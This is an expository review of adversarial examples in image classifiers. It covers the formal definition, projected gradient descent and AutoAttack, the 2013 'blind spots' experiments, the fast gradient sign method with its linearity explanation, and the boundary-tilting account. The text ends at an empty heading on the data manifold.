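# Adversarial examples in neural networks and what they show about learning as function fitting

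## What an adversarial example is and how one is found

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong although a person would see no relevant difference. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes a photograph of a pig that an image classifier labels an airliner after someone adds a pattern too faint to see.

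Researchers were already studying inputs crafted to get past spam filters when they first described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), notes that other kinds of model have the same weakness, including logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines. Most of the research concerns images. The errors are puzzling because a network that fails on the altered image of the pig may correctly classify more than nine in ten ordinary photographs that it has never processed before.

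### A classifier as a fitted function

Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, including cat, truck and airplane. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total (Stanford CS231n lecture slides, 2025).

A classifier is a function that takes those 3,072 numbers and returns ten scores, one for each class. The class with the highest score is its answer. The simplest classifier multiplies the numbers by a table of weights with ten rows and 3,072 columns, then adds a constant to each of the ten results. A neural network runs many such steps one after another, with a simple non-linear operation between them. The weights and constants are its parameters, usually written as θ.

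Engineers find the parameters θ by function fitting, which means choosing values that make the outputs match given examples as closely as possible. The loss is a number that measures how bad the match is. The common choice is the cross-entropy loss, which converts the ten scores into probabilities that add up to one and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

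Gradient descent then does the fitting. The computer works out, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose a little, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times on small batches of images. Standard training is this procedure on unaltered examples, and its target is an average:

minimise over θ: (1/N) · Σ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

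Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ its correct label, L the loss and N the number of images. Test accuracy, the share of held-out images that the fitted function classifies correctly, is an average too. *Adversarial Robustness*, a conference tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, lists reliance on the fraction of mistakes during testing as a limitation of supervised learning.

If we rescale each pixel value to run from 0 to 1, every possible image is a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, called the input space. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes. A linear classifier's boundary consists of flat sheets, described as "hyperplanes cutting up space" in Farhadi and Pratt's (2024) slides, *Loss Functions Optimization*, while a neural network's boundary can bend. Test accuracy depends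 only on which side of the boundary the 10,000 test points fall, so it does not measure how close the boundary is to them.

### Norms, budgets and the formal definition

Whether a change counts as slight depends on how we measure its size, and two measures are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many values change. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The budget, written ε, is the largest size a perturbation may have under the chosen norm.

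The usual limit on a perturbation in CIFAR-10 is an L∞ norm of 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so each value can change by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. If all 3,072 values change by the full amount, the L2 norm of the perturbation is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74.

The largest change that the budget permits is a thirteenth of the typical distance between two random points in the cube. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the expected squared distance between two such points as 3072/6 = 512, which makes them about 22.6 apart. Random points look like television static, and two real photographs are probably somewhat closer together, but the comparison only needs to be right to an order of magnitude. The altered pig is still far nearer to the original pig than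 to almost any other image.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state the definition formally. Take an image x that the classifier g correctly assigns to class c. An image z is an adversarial example for g at x if it meets three conditions:

- the highest score in g(z) belongs to a class other than c;
- the distance from x to z is at most ε;
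- z is a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

This version uses a small norm in place of the condition that a person would see no relevant difference, and the substitution works only within limits. With an L∞ budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could be expected to label correctly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) makes this point in response to an earlier claim of robustness at 0.7. The norm can also be large for changes that people ignore. Shifting a photograph of a pig two pixels to the left changes many pixel values by a large amount, but the photograph still shows the same pig. A budget of 8/255 is a convention, small enough that the true label is rarely in dispute.

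### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to find such a z reuses the machinery of training. During training the images stay fixed and the parameters move so that the loss falls. In an attack the parameters stay fixed and the pixel values move so that the loss rises:

maximise over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here δ is the perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a solution in small steps. Despite its name, it performs gradient ascent. For an L∞ budget, the procedure is as follows.

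1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This is a list of 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel value rose slightly. The computer obtains all of them in one forward and one backward pass through the network.
3. Step uphill. Raise by a fixed amount α every value whose gradient is positive, and lower by α every value whose gradient is negative.
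4. Project back into the budget. Wherever a value has strayed more than ε from its original, set it to the nearest permitted value. Do the same for values below 0 or above 1.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

As a formula, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

with Π for the projection. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient because the L∞ norm gives each pixel value its own allowance. A value with a shallow gradient may as well use all of it, since this takes nothing away from the others. Under an L2 budget the values share one allowance, so the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation when it grows too long.

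The CIFAR-10 experiments in the 2017 paper used ε = 8 and α = 2, in units of the 0 to 255 scale. Suppose one colour value is 100 in the original image, so it may range from 92 to 108, and the random start puts it at 103. If the gradient is positive three times running, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The other 3,071 values have also moved, so the gradient may now turn negative, in which case the value goes to 106. Seven steps in the same direction can move a value 14 units across its 16-unit range. A faster attack takes a single step of size ε, but it works well only where the gradient at the starting point predicts well how the loss changes across the whole neighbourhood.

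This procedure is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows every parameter of the network. That assumption is right for a study of what the network has learned, since the aim is to use any available means to find where the function goes wrong, though it would be generous to the attacker in a study of security.

### Why robust accuracy is only ever an estimate

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Measuring it directly would require checking all of those perturbations for each image. If pixel values are whole numbers and each can change by up to eight levels in either direction, each value has up to 17 settings. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so it has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted variants, a number with 3,780 digits.

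Researchers therefore run attacks and count the images on which every attack fails. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists for that image, but when every attack fails, the search may have missed one. This makes the measured robust accuracy an upper bound on the true one, as Salvatore and colleagues stress. Their standard CIFAR-10 network has an accuracy of 94.78% on unaltered images and a robust accuracy of 0%, which must be the true figure because accuracy can't be below zero.

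In a 2017 paper, Mądry and colleagues tested several attacks on a network they had trained to resist them. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. The network was the same throughout, so its accuracy under attack fell only because the search improved.

An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. If a network gives the correct class a probability very close to one, the computer may round the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow and stays where it is, although there may be an error nearby. Multiplying all ten scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of the network's answers. Croce and Hein found a published model in nearly this condition, with a gradient of zero for almost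 every pixel value. When they divided its scores by a constant, which also left its answers unchanged, PGD began to find errors. Such effects are called gradient masking, and they have misled many people. Wiyatno and colleagues describe how an attack paper exposed gradient masking in a group of defences shortly after a leading conference had accepted them in 2018.

AutoAttack, the test Croce and Hein built in response, runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss based on ratios of score differences, which rescaling the scores does not change. The third attack looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients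 and keeps those that help.

Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 deterministic models from published defences. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the model's designers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. The largest gap between attacks was for a CIFAR-10 defence that appeared robust under the cross-entropy version of PGD, with 89.48% accuracy, but had 0.00% accuracy under the ensemble.

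These estimates are still useful. The 2017 team ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggests that a competent search seldom misses a much higher loss, though it can't rule out an isolated peak. For some networks, mathematicians can also prove a lower bound on robust accuracy. One model for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at its budget, and AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 93.96%, so the true value is known to within one percentage point. Such proofs were not yet competitive on CIFAR-10 at large budgets when Croce and Hein wrote. In that setting, a reported robust accuracy is best read as the result of the strongest search so far.

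### The average and the worst case

Standard training minimises the average loss over natural images, while an attack searches near one of those images for the point where the loss is highest. A function can have a very low average loss and still have a very high loss at such points, because the altered images almost never occur in nature and so add almost nothing to the average. Mądry and colleagues conclude in their MIT lecture notes that adversarial examples should not surprise us, because correct answers under attack are "completely orthogonal" to the problem that training is meant to solve. Adversarial training changes that problem by putting the attacker's maximisation inside the training objective.

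This shows that nothing in standard training forbids errors close to natural images, but not why such errors exist within 8/255 of practically every image. Training never constrained the network's answers on the 10,000 test images either, yet the network gets most of those right. Random noise seldom fools it, according to the same lecture notes, while a calculated perturbation does so easily. Any theory of adversarial examples therefore has to explain both why the fitted function extends sensibly to new photographs and most small changes, and why it fails along particular directions that a search can find.

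There are plenty of theories, and Salvatore and colleagues, who review most of them, wrote in March 2026 that researchers had reached no consensus. Supporters of the main candidates would put them roughly like this:

- Networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, so thousands of tiny changes that push the same way add up to a large change in the scores.
- The decision boundary lies at a tilt to the data and passes close to natural images along directions in which those images barely vary.
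- In a space with very many dimensions, even a small rate of error puts some error close to almost every point.
- Training examples cover only the data manifold, the small part of input space where natural images lie, and the function is unreliable just outside it.
- Learning a robust classifier takes far more examples than learning an accurate one, and the usual training sets are too small.
- Networks rely on non-robust features, patterns that do predict the label on natural images but that a tiny change can reverse.
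- Networks pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions, a condition known as superposition, and the overlap lets a small change to the input disturb many features at once.
- The set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to any one class, its perceptual manifold, fills so much of input space that every image lies close to every class.

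## The 2013 experiments that found blind spots in image classifiers

Attacks on learned classifiers began about ten years before the work on deep image networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters by changing a few words. Such a filter gives each word a fixed weight, so a spammer can keep a message readable while misspelling the words that count most towards spam or adding words that count towards legitimate mail.

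Many researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked a detector of malicious PDF files built on a non-linear support vector machine (SVM), a type of classifier that was popular before deep networks. Their most aggressive attack worked on only 0.025% of the files, which they attributed to the non-linear transformation because it seemed too hard to invert. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, showed that an attacker doesn't need to invert it, because the gradient gives the direction in which to change the input. Their attack could only add keywords to a PDF file, but five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear SVM. An attacker without access to the target could train a copy on 100 files and do nearly as well. Neural networks were harder to evade, because their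 scores were so flat far from the boundary that gradient descent stalled. Adding a term that pulled the altered file towards legitimate ones improved the attack on them.

Biggio and colleagues also suggested that such errors arise because training barely constrains a classifier's score in regions with few examples, so the score there can take almost any value. They called such a region a "blind spot" if the classifier labels inputs there as legitimate.

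In *Christian Szegedy*, an interview published by the data company Scale AI, the Google researcher recalls finding the effect in image networks in 2011, setting it aside for almost two years, and planning a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks". The finding appeared in late 2013 in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, says he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write that paper. In 2024 the machine-learning conference ICLR named it runner-up for its first Test of Time award.

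### What the team expected and how it searched

Szegedy's team wanted to find out what image networks had learned. According to Biggio and Roli, the team looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network put it in another class, and expected to see a different background or a visibly different object.

This assumed that the network was smooth, meaning that if x is a training image and r is a small enough change, the network should give x + r a high probability of belonging to the same class as x. The assumption is reasonable for photographs, since a change too small to see does not alter what the photograph shows. Many older classification methods rely on it.

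To test it, the team fixed an image x and a wrong class l, and looked for the shortest r that would make the network answer l. No practical method solves that problem exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a sum instead:

minimise over r: c · ‖r‖ + L(θ, x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

The first term penalises large changes. The second is the ordinary training loss computed with the wrong label, l, so it falls as the network gives l a higher probability. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The search barely changes the image if c is too high and changes it more than necessary if c is too low, so the team ran the search with different values of c.

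The search used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses the gradients from recent steps to estimate how the function curves. The box constraint keeps pixel values valid. Unlike PGD, this search keeps the wrong class l fixed and shrinks the perturbation. The size of the perturbation it finds is an upper bound on the distance from the image to the nearest point that the network assigns to l.

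### Errors on every network tested

The team tested networks trained on three datasets. The first was MNIST, whose 60,000 training digits are grey images of 28 by 28 pixels. The second was ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs used to train the network now known as AlexNet. The third was a set of some ten million unlabelled YouTube images. A network with about a billion parameters had learned from these images and was then used to distinguish cars from other things. For every image they tried on every network, the team found an adversarial example that a person could hardly tell from the original.

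"Intriguing properties of neural networks" measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For AlexNet, the average over 64 images was about 0.0065, which is less than two levels on the 0 to 255 scale. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph printed in the paper as an ostrich.

The MNIST experiments used six classifiers. Three were linear and differed in weight decay, a penalty on large weights that keeps the fitted function simple. Two were networks with two hidden layers, one with 100 units per layer and the other with 200. The sixth was a linear classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input. The 100-unit and 200-unit networks misclassified none of their training digits and about 1.6% of test digits. An average distortion of 0.058 reduced the smaller one's accuracy to zero, and 0.065 did the same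 for the larger. For a 784-pixel image, a distortion of 0.058 corresponds to an L2 norm of about 1.6.

Random noise had far less effect. Even when the team added so much that people could hardly read the digits, the classifier got 51% of them right.

### Transfer between networks

An adversarial example might depend on chance details of one training run, such as the random starting weights, so the team tested each classifier on digits altered to fool the others. The table shows the error rates.

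| Digits altered to fool | Linear, weak decay | Linear, medium decay | Linear, strong decay | Network, 100 units | Network, 200 units | Auto-encoder | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium decay | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| Linear, strong decay | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 | 0.14 |
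| Network, 100 units | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 0.058 |
| Network, 200 units | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 | 0.086 |
| None (random noise) | 5 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| None (random noise) | 15.6 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 0.3 |

The linear classifier with strong decay gets about a fifth of ordinary digits wrong, so its 21.1% error rate on digits altered to fool the smaller network shows almost no transfer. The digits altered to fool that linear classifier are much better evidence of transfer. They cause error rates of 48.1% and 47% on the two networks, while random noise more than twice as large causes error rates of 5% and 4.3%.

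Next, to train networks on separate data, the team split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images each. Networks A and B trained on the first half and had hidden layers of different sizes (100 and 100 units for A, 123 and 456 for B). Network C had the same layout as A but trained on the second half. All three misclassified about 2% of ordinary test images.

| Digits altered to fool | Distortion | Errors of A (%) | Errors of B (%) | Errors of C (%) |
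|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.062 | 100 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| B | 0.059 | 6.25 | 100 | 5.1 |
| C | 0.058 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 100 |
| None (random noise) | 0.06 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| A, lengthened | 0.1 | 100 | 98 | 43 |
| B, lengthened | 0.1 | 96 | 100 | 22 |
| C, lengthened | 0.1 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
| None (random noise) | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Each perturbation was only just large enough to fool the network it was made for. At that size, perturbations raised the error rates of networks trained on the other half of the data from between 2% and 3% to between 5% and 8%. This increase is small, but the test is strict because the search stops as soon as it crosses the first network's decision boundary, so the perturbation does not cross a second network's boundary that is even slightly farther out. When the team lengthened each perturbation to 0.1 without changing its direction, these error rates rose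 to between 22% and 50%. With random noise of the same size, they stayed under 3%.

Overfitting, in its simple form, means that a function fits accidental features of its training examples. Two training sets with no examples in common have different accidental features, so functions overfitted to them should make errors on different inputs, and a perturbation computed for A should affect C no more than noise does. The linear classifier with strong decay is further evidence against overfitting as the explanation. It misclassified 21.2% of its training digits and 20% of test digits, so if anything it underfitted its training set, and it still had adversarial examples.

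The two halves of MNIST do come from the same source. Goodfellow illustrates the consequence with two linear classifiers trained on different sets of 3s and 7s, which learn similar weights and therefore have similar adversarial examples. He credits Szegedy's team with first observing that adversarial examples transfer between models. Biggio and Roli claim that their own group ran the first such experiment in a 2013 paper, in which the attacker's copy of a classifier was trained on different data.

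### How much each layer can amplify a change

A tiny change in the pixels can alter the network's answer only if the network enlarges that change. Szegedy's team examined how much the weights could enlarge such a change. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 3, inputs 0.1 apart produce outputs at most 0.3 apart. Some layers multiply their input by a table of weights and then replace negative results with zero. The replacement never moves two points further apart, so the layer's constant is at most the largest factor by which the multiplication alone can increase the distance.

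The bound for a chain of layers is the product of their separate bounds. The team's figures for AlexNet were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights all over the image, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three layers after them. If we leave aside pooling and normalisation, the running product is

2.75 → 27.5 → 192.5 → 1,444 → 15,881 → 49,550 → 198,198 → 792,792

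A change in the image could therefore grow by a factor of up to about 793,000 between the image and the scores. Even if the top score leads the next by 10, which is near-certainty, the bound guarantees the same answer only for changes with an L2 norm below about 0.00001, far less than changing one pixel by one level.

The true factor may be much smaller, because each layer reaches its maximum in one particular direction, and these directions need not line up. For example, one layer might multiply the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they return every input unchanged. Szegedy and his co-authors proposed penalising the bounds during training because a small bound would prove that no small change to the input can alter the answer. They recognised that a large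 bound does not prove that such changes exist.

In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), the statistician Cosma Shalizi did not find the analysis a persuasive explanation. A Lipschitz constant measures the most a function stretches distances anywhere in input space, while an adversarial example depends on what the function does near one image. The bounds also don't explain why networks with different weights would make the same errors.

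### Rare pockets

The team tentatively explained adversarial examples as "pockets" of very low probability, which random sampling around an image would almost never hit but an optimiser can find. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line, although a number drawn at random is almost certainly not rational. Adversarial examples might likewise lie near almost every test image yet be too rare to appear in a test set.

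Such errors would hardly affect the average that training minimises, so Shalizi suggested that "the network is doing exactly what it's designed to do".

The comparison with the rationals can't be literally true. A network's scores change continuously with the pixels, so if the right class scores highest on some image, it also scores highest on every image close enough to it. For the same reason, every adversarial example has a small region of errors around it. The open question is how large and how connected these regions are.

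If the blind spots are small and isolated, random noise should seldom land in one, and in the experiments it seldom did. But the same result would occur if they were part of a large region behind a flat boundary, so it doesn't show which is the case. Suppose the boundary is 1.7 away from an MNIST image, which corresponds to a distortion of about 0.06. Random noise with the same distortion has the same total length but spreads it over 784 directions, so it typically moves the image only about 0.06 towards the boundary.

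A better test is to start from an adversarial example and change it slightly at random. If the example lies in a small pocket of errors, the change should usually restore the correct answer. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) set out to probe the pixel space in this way. It reports that other researchers were already claiming that the errors fill large, connected regions. Later measurements are also evidence against isolated pockets.

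It should also be possible to fill the pockets. Szegedy's team kept a changing pool of adversarial examples in the training data of a network with two layers of 100 units each, and its error on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone. This helped only when the team also altered the outputs of the hidden layers. A lower error on ordinary digits doesn't show that the pockets were gone, and Shalizi wondered whether such training merely moves them around.

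When two networks were trained on separate halves of MNIST, perturbations computed to fool one also fooled the other up to half the time. This transfer is the hardest result to explain if the pockets of misclassified inputs are accidents of fitting, because each network would then have its own pockets and a perturbation computed for one would rarely fool another. A later theory attributes transfer to predictive features that the networks share.

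## The panda image and the explanation from linearity

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks misclassify adversarial examples because the networks are too linear. Non-linearity, which lets a function change its answer abruptly over a tiny distance, would be the more likely cause if adversarial examples lay in rare, isolated pockets.

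Their paper is best known for a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier built at Google, labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence (the probability it gave that label). The team then moved the pixel values up or down by 0.007, in the units GoogLeNet uses, and GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists, reprints the images with these figures. The change is about as large as the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, and Goodfellow says in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that it is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the photograph at all. Since image files round such differences away, a classifier should not respond to them.

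### Many small changes that add up

The argument begins with a linear classifier for two classes. It needs only a single list w, with one weight for each of the n pixel values, and one constant b. It picks the first class if the score is above zero and the second if it is below:

score(x) = w · x + b

A perturbation δ changes the score by w · δ, the sum of wᵢδᵢ over all n values. No δᵢ may exceed ε in either direction. Each term is therefore largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as its weight. The best choice is δ = ε · sign(w), and it shifts the score by

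ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where m is the average absolute weight. To lower the score, an attacker subtracts the same δ. The L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε however many pixels the image has, while the shift grows in proportion to n.

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values. If the average absolute weight is 0.01 and each value changes by the usual maximum of 8/255, each change shifts the score by only about 0.0003 on average, but together they shift it by about 0.96.

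Now suppose every value changes by the same amount but a coin toss decides the sign. About half the terms raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The typical size of the sum is √n times the size of one term, which gives 0.017 if all the weights are equally large. The aligned change then moves the score √3072, or about 55, times as far as the random one, although the two perturbations have the same L∞ and L2 norms. The ratio is lower if the weights differ in size, for example about 44 if they follow a bell curve.

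The aligned change would move an image with a score of 0.5 to −0.46, putting it in the wrong class. The random change would nearly always leave the score between 0.46 and 0.54. Szegedy's team had found this contrast between calculated perturbations and noise in 2013, and it can arise without pockets of adversarial examples. Goodfellow and his co-authors called the effect "accidental steganography" because the score follows a faint signal hidden in the image, even though the visible content is far stronger.

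### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single list of weights, but close to any given image the gradient of the loss can take their place. For a small δ,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g · δ, with g = ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

The right-hand side is linear in δ, so the reasoning above gives the best perturbation at once:

δ = ε · sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method, the single-step attack that PGD repeats in smaller steps. It needs one gradient computation, while the L-BFGS search of 2013 needed many.

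The method is exact for a two-class linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues expected a single step to work on deep networks too, because engineers make them nearly linear so that gradient descent can train them easily. For example, the common rectified linear unit outputs zero for negative inputs and follows a straight line for positive ones, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

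The table gives the results of the attack on four classifiers.

| Classifier | Data | ε | Error rate on altered images (%) | Average confidence in wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ten classes | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9 | 79.3 |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4 | 97.6 |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15 | 96.6 |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4 | 1.2 |

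These budgets are much larger than the one for the panda. On MNIST, a change of 0.25 is a quarter of the way from black to white. The change is easy to see, but people can still read the digits without difficulty. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed values with a standard deviation of about 0.5.

The team also trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on altered ones. Adversarial examples therefore don't require extreme non-linearity. When the team averaged twelve maxout networks with different random seeds, the attack still produced an error rate of 91.1%, so adversarial examples aren't quirks of a single training run.

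High error rates are only modest evidence that deep networks behave linearly, because a single step can succeed whenever the loss keeps rising along the way. Better evidence came from following a line through an image in the attack direction and recording the network's ten class scores at each point. The scores changed linearly over long stretches, and once the answer became wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. If adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets, the answer would have switched between right and wrong along the line.

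### Evidence from other models

The table includes a radial basis function (RBF) network for contrast because it is far from linear. Each unit responds strongly only near a stored centre, and its response falls off with distance in every direction. A linear score keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data. The team fed both kinds of model random noise and counted any answer with more than 50% confidence as an error. The error rate was 98.35% for a maxout network, 59.8% for a linear classifier and zero for the RBF network.

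Under the fast gradient sign attack, the RBF network's average confidence was 1.2% on the digits it got wrong, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test digits. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks "naturally immune" in the sense that they have low confidence when they are wrong. The network still misclassified more than half of the altered digits, and these count as adversarial examples under the usual definition, which considers only the highest-scoring class. These results are good evidence that linearity makes the errors confident, but weaker evidence that it causes them.

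RBF networks also generalise poorly. When the team built deeper models with enough of this kind of non-linearity to resist the attack, gradient descent could not fit them well even to the training set. The team concluded that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb."

The linear account also offers an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models. Linear classifiers trained on different parts of the data share adversarial examples because their weights are similar, and the team suggested that all networks trained on a task resemble the linear classifier for that task. To test this, they altered digits to fool a maxout network, then ran a linear classifier and an RBF network on the same digits. When the linear classifier and the maxout network both misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network,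 the figure was 54.3%.

The higher figure fits the hypothesis, but 54.3% is also well above the one in nine expected if the models picked wrong digits at random. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour. Another possibility is that some digits look alike, so almost any classifier is more likely to mistake a damaged 4 for a 9 than for a 0.

### A linear classifier without the problem

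Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the shift of ε · m · n means little by itself. The classifier's ordinary score, w · x, is also a sum over n pixels. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image grows, the score also grows in proportion to n, and the ratio of the shift to the score stays the same.

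They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. A linear SVM had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the test digits, they needed a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both amount to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel. The perturbations were equally visible, so the extra dimensions had not made the classifier easier to fool.

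This objection doesn't affect the √n ratio, because the ratio compares an aligned change with a random one. Enlarging the image widens the gap between them, but only because the effect of random noise shrinks relative to the score.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear SVM on 5,000 images of each class, and it separated new images perfectly. Its weights were close to zero on the left half and about equal on the right.

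We can see why no attack works by writing down when one succeeds. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, a perturbation within the L∞ budget can change a linear classifier's answer exactly when

|w · x + b| < ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

Suppose the 5,000 weights on the right half all equal 1. An all-white right half then adds up to 5,000 and an all-black one to 0, so the boundary lies at 2,500, and every image is 2,500 away from it. The largest possible shift in the score is 5,000ε, so ε must exceed 0.5 to change the classification. At that point the right half is past mid-grey, and a person would also have trouble saying which class the image belongs to. An ε of 8/255 shifts the score by only 157.

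High dimension and linearity therefore cause adversarial examples only if the classifier's total weight is also large compared with the scores it gives to natural images.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin proposed one way this can happen. Natural images vary a great deal in some directions of input space and hardly at all in others. A decision boundary has to separate the classes where the images are, but it also extends beyond them, and it can tilt until it passes very close to the images.

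In a small example of the effect, each image is described by two numbers, u and v. In one class u is about 1, in the other it is about −1, and v is almost always within 0.002 of zero. One classifier uses the score u, and another uses u + 10v. On natural images 10v is no larger than about 0.02, so the two classifiers give practically the same answers and have the same test accuracy. The distance from a point to a linear boundary is the size of its score divided by the length of the weight vector. For a typical image this distance is 1 with the first classifier and 1/√101, or about 0.1, with the second. An attacker who changes v can therefore fool the second classifier with a perturbation about a tenth as long as the first classifier requires.

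Tanay and Griffin calculated a similar case for normally distributed data whose variance in one direction is a millionth of its variance in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes only 0.2% of the answers but, by the same geometry, brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical image.

They attributed the tilted boundary to overfitting. To test this, they replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem with pure noise, so that no classifier could label all new images correctly, and trained two SVMs. They then measured the angle between each SVM's weight vector and the line joining the average images of the two classes. The SVM that was allowed to misclassify some training images had an angle of about 3 degrees and only weak adversarial examples. The SVM that had to fit every training image, including the noise, had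 an angle of about 87 degrees. A barely visible perturbation that looked like noise could fool it, much as with GoogLeNet, although this classifier was linear.

On the 3s and 7s, the angle rose from about 4 to 83 degrees as Tanay and Griffin weakened the regularisation, the penalty that keeps the weights small. Test error was lowest between these extremes. With little regularisation, the weights shifted towards directions in which the digits vary little. Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks have adversarial examples for the same reason, though they admitted that nobody yet knew how to regularise a deep network effectively.

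Tilting is well supported for linear classifiers, but its link to overfitting is weaker. Tanay and Griffin also rescaled each pixel by how much it varies before training the SVM. This increased the angle to about 86 degrees, yet test error fell slightly, to 1.2%. A boundary can evidently tilt without losing accuracy on new images, perhaps because some low-variance directions carry real information about the label. Overfitting also does not easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

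### Adversarial examples on and off the data manifold

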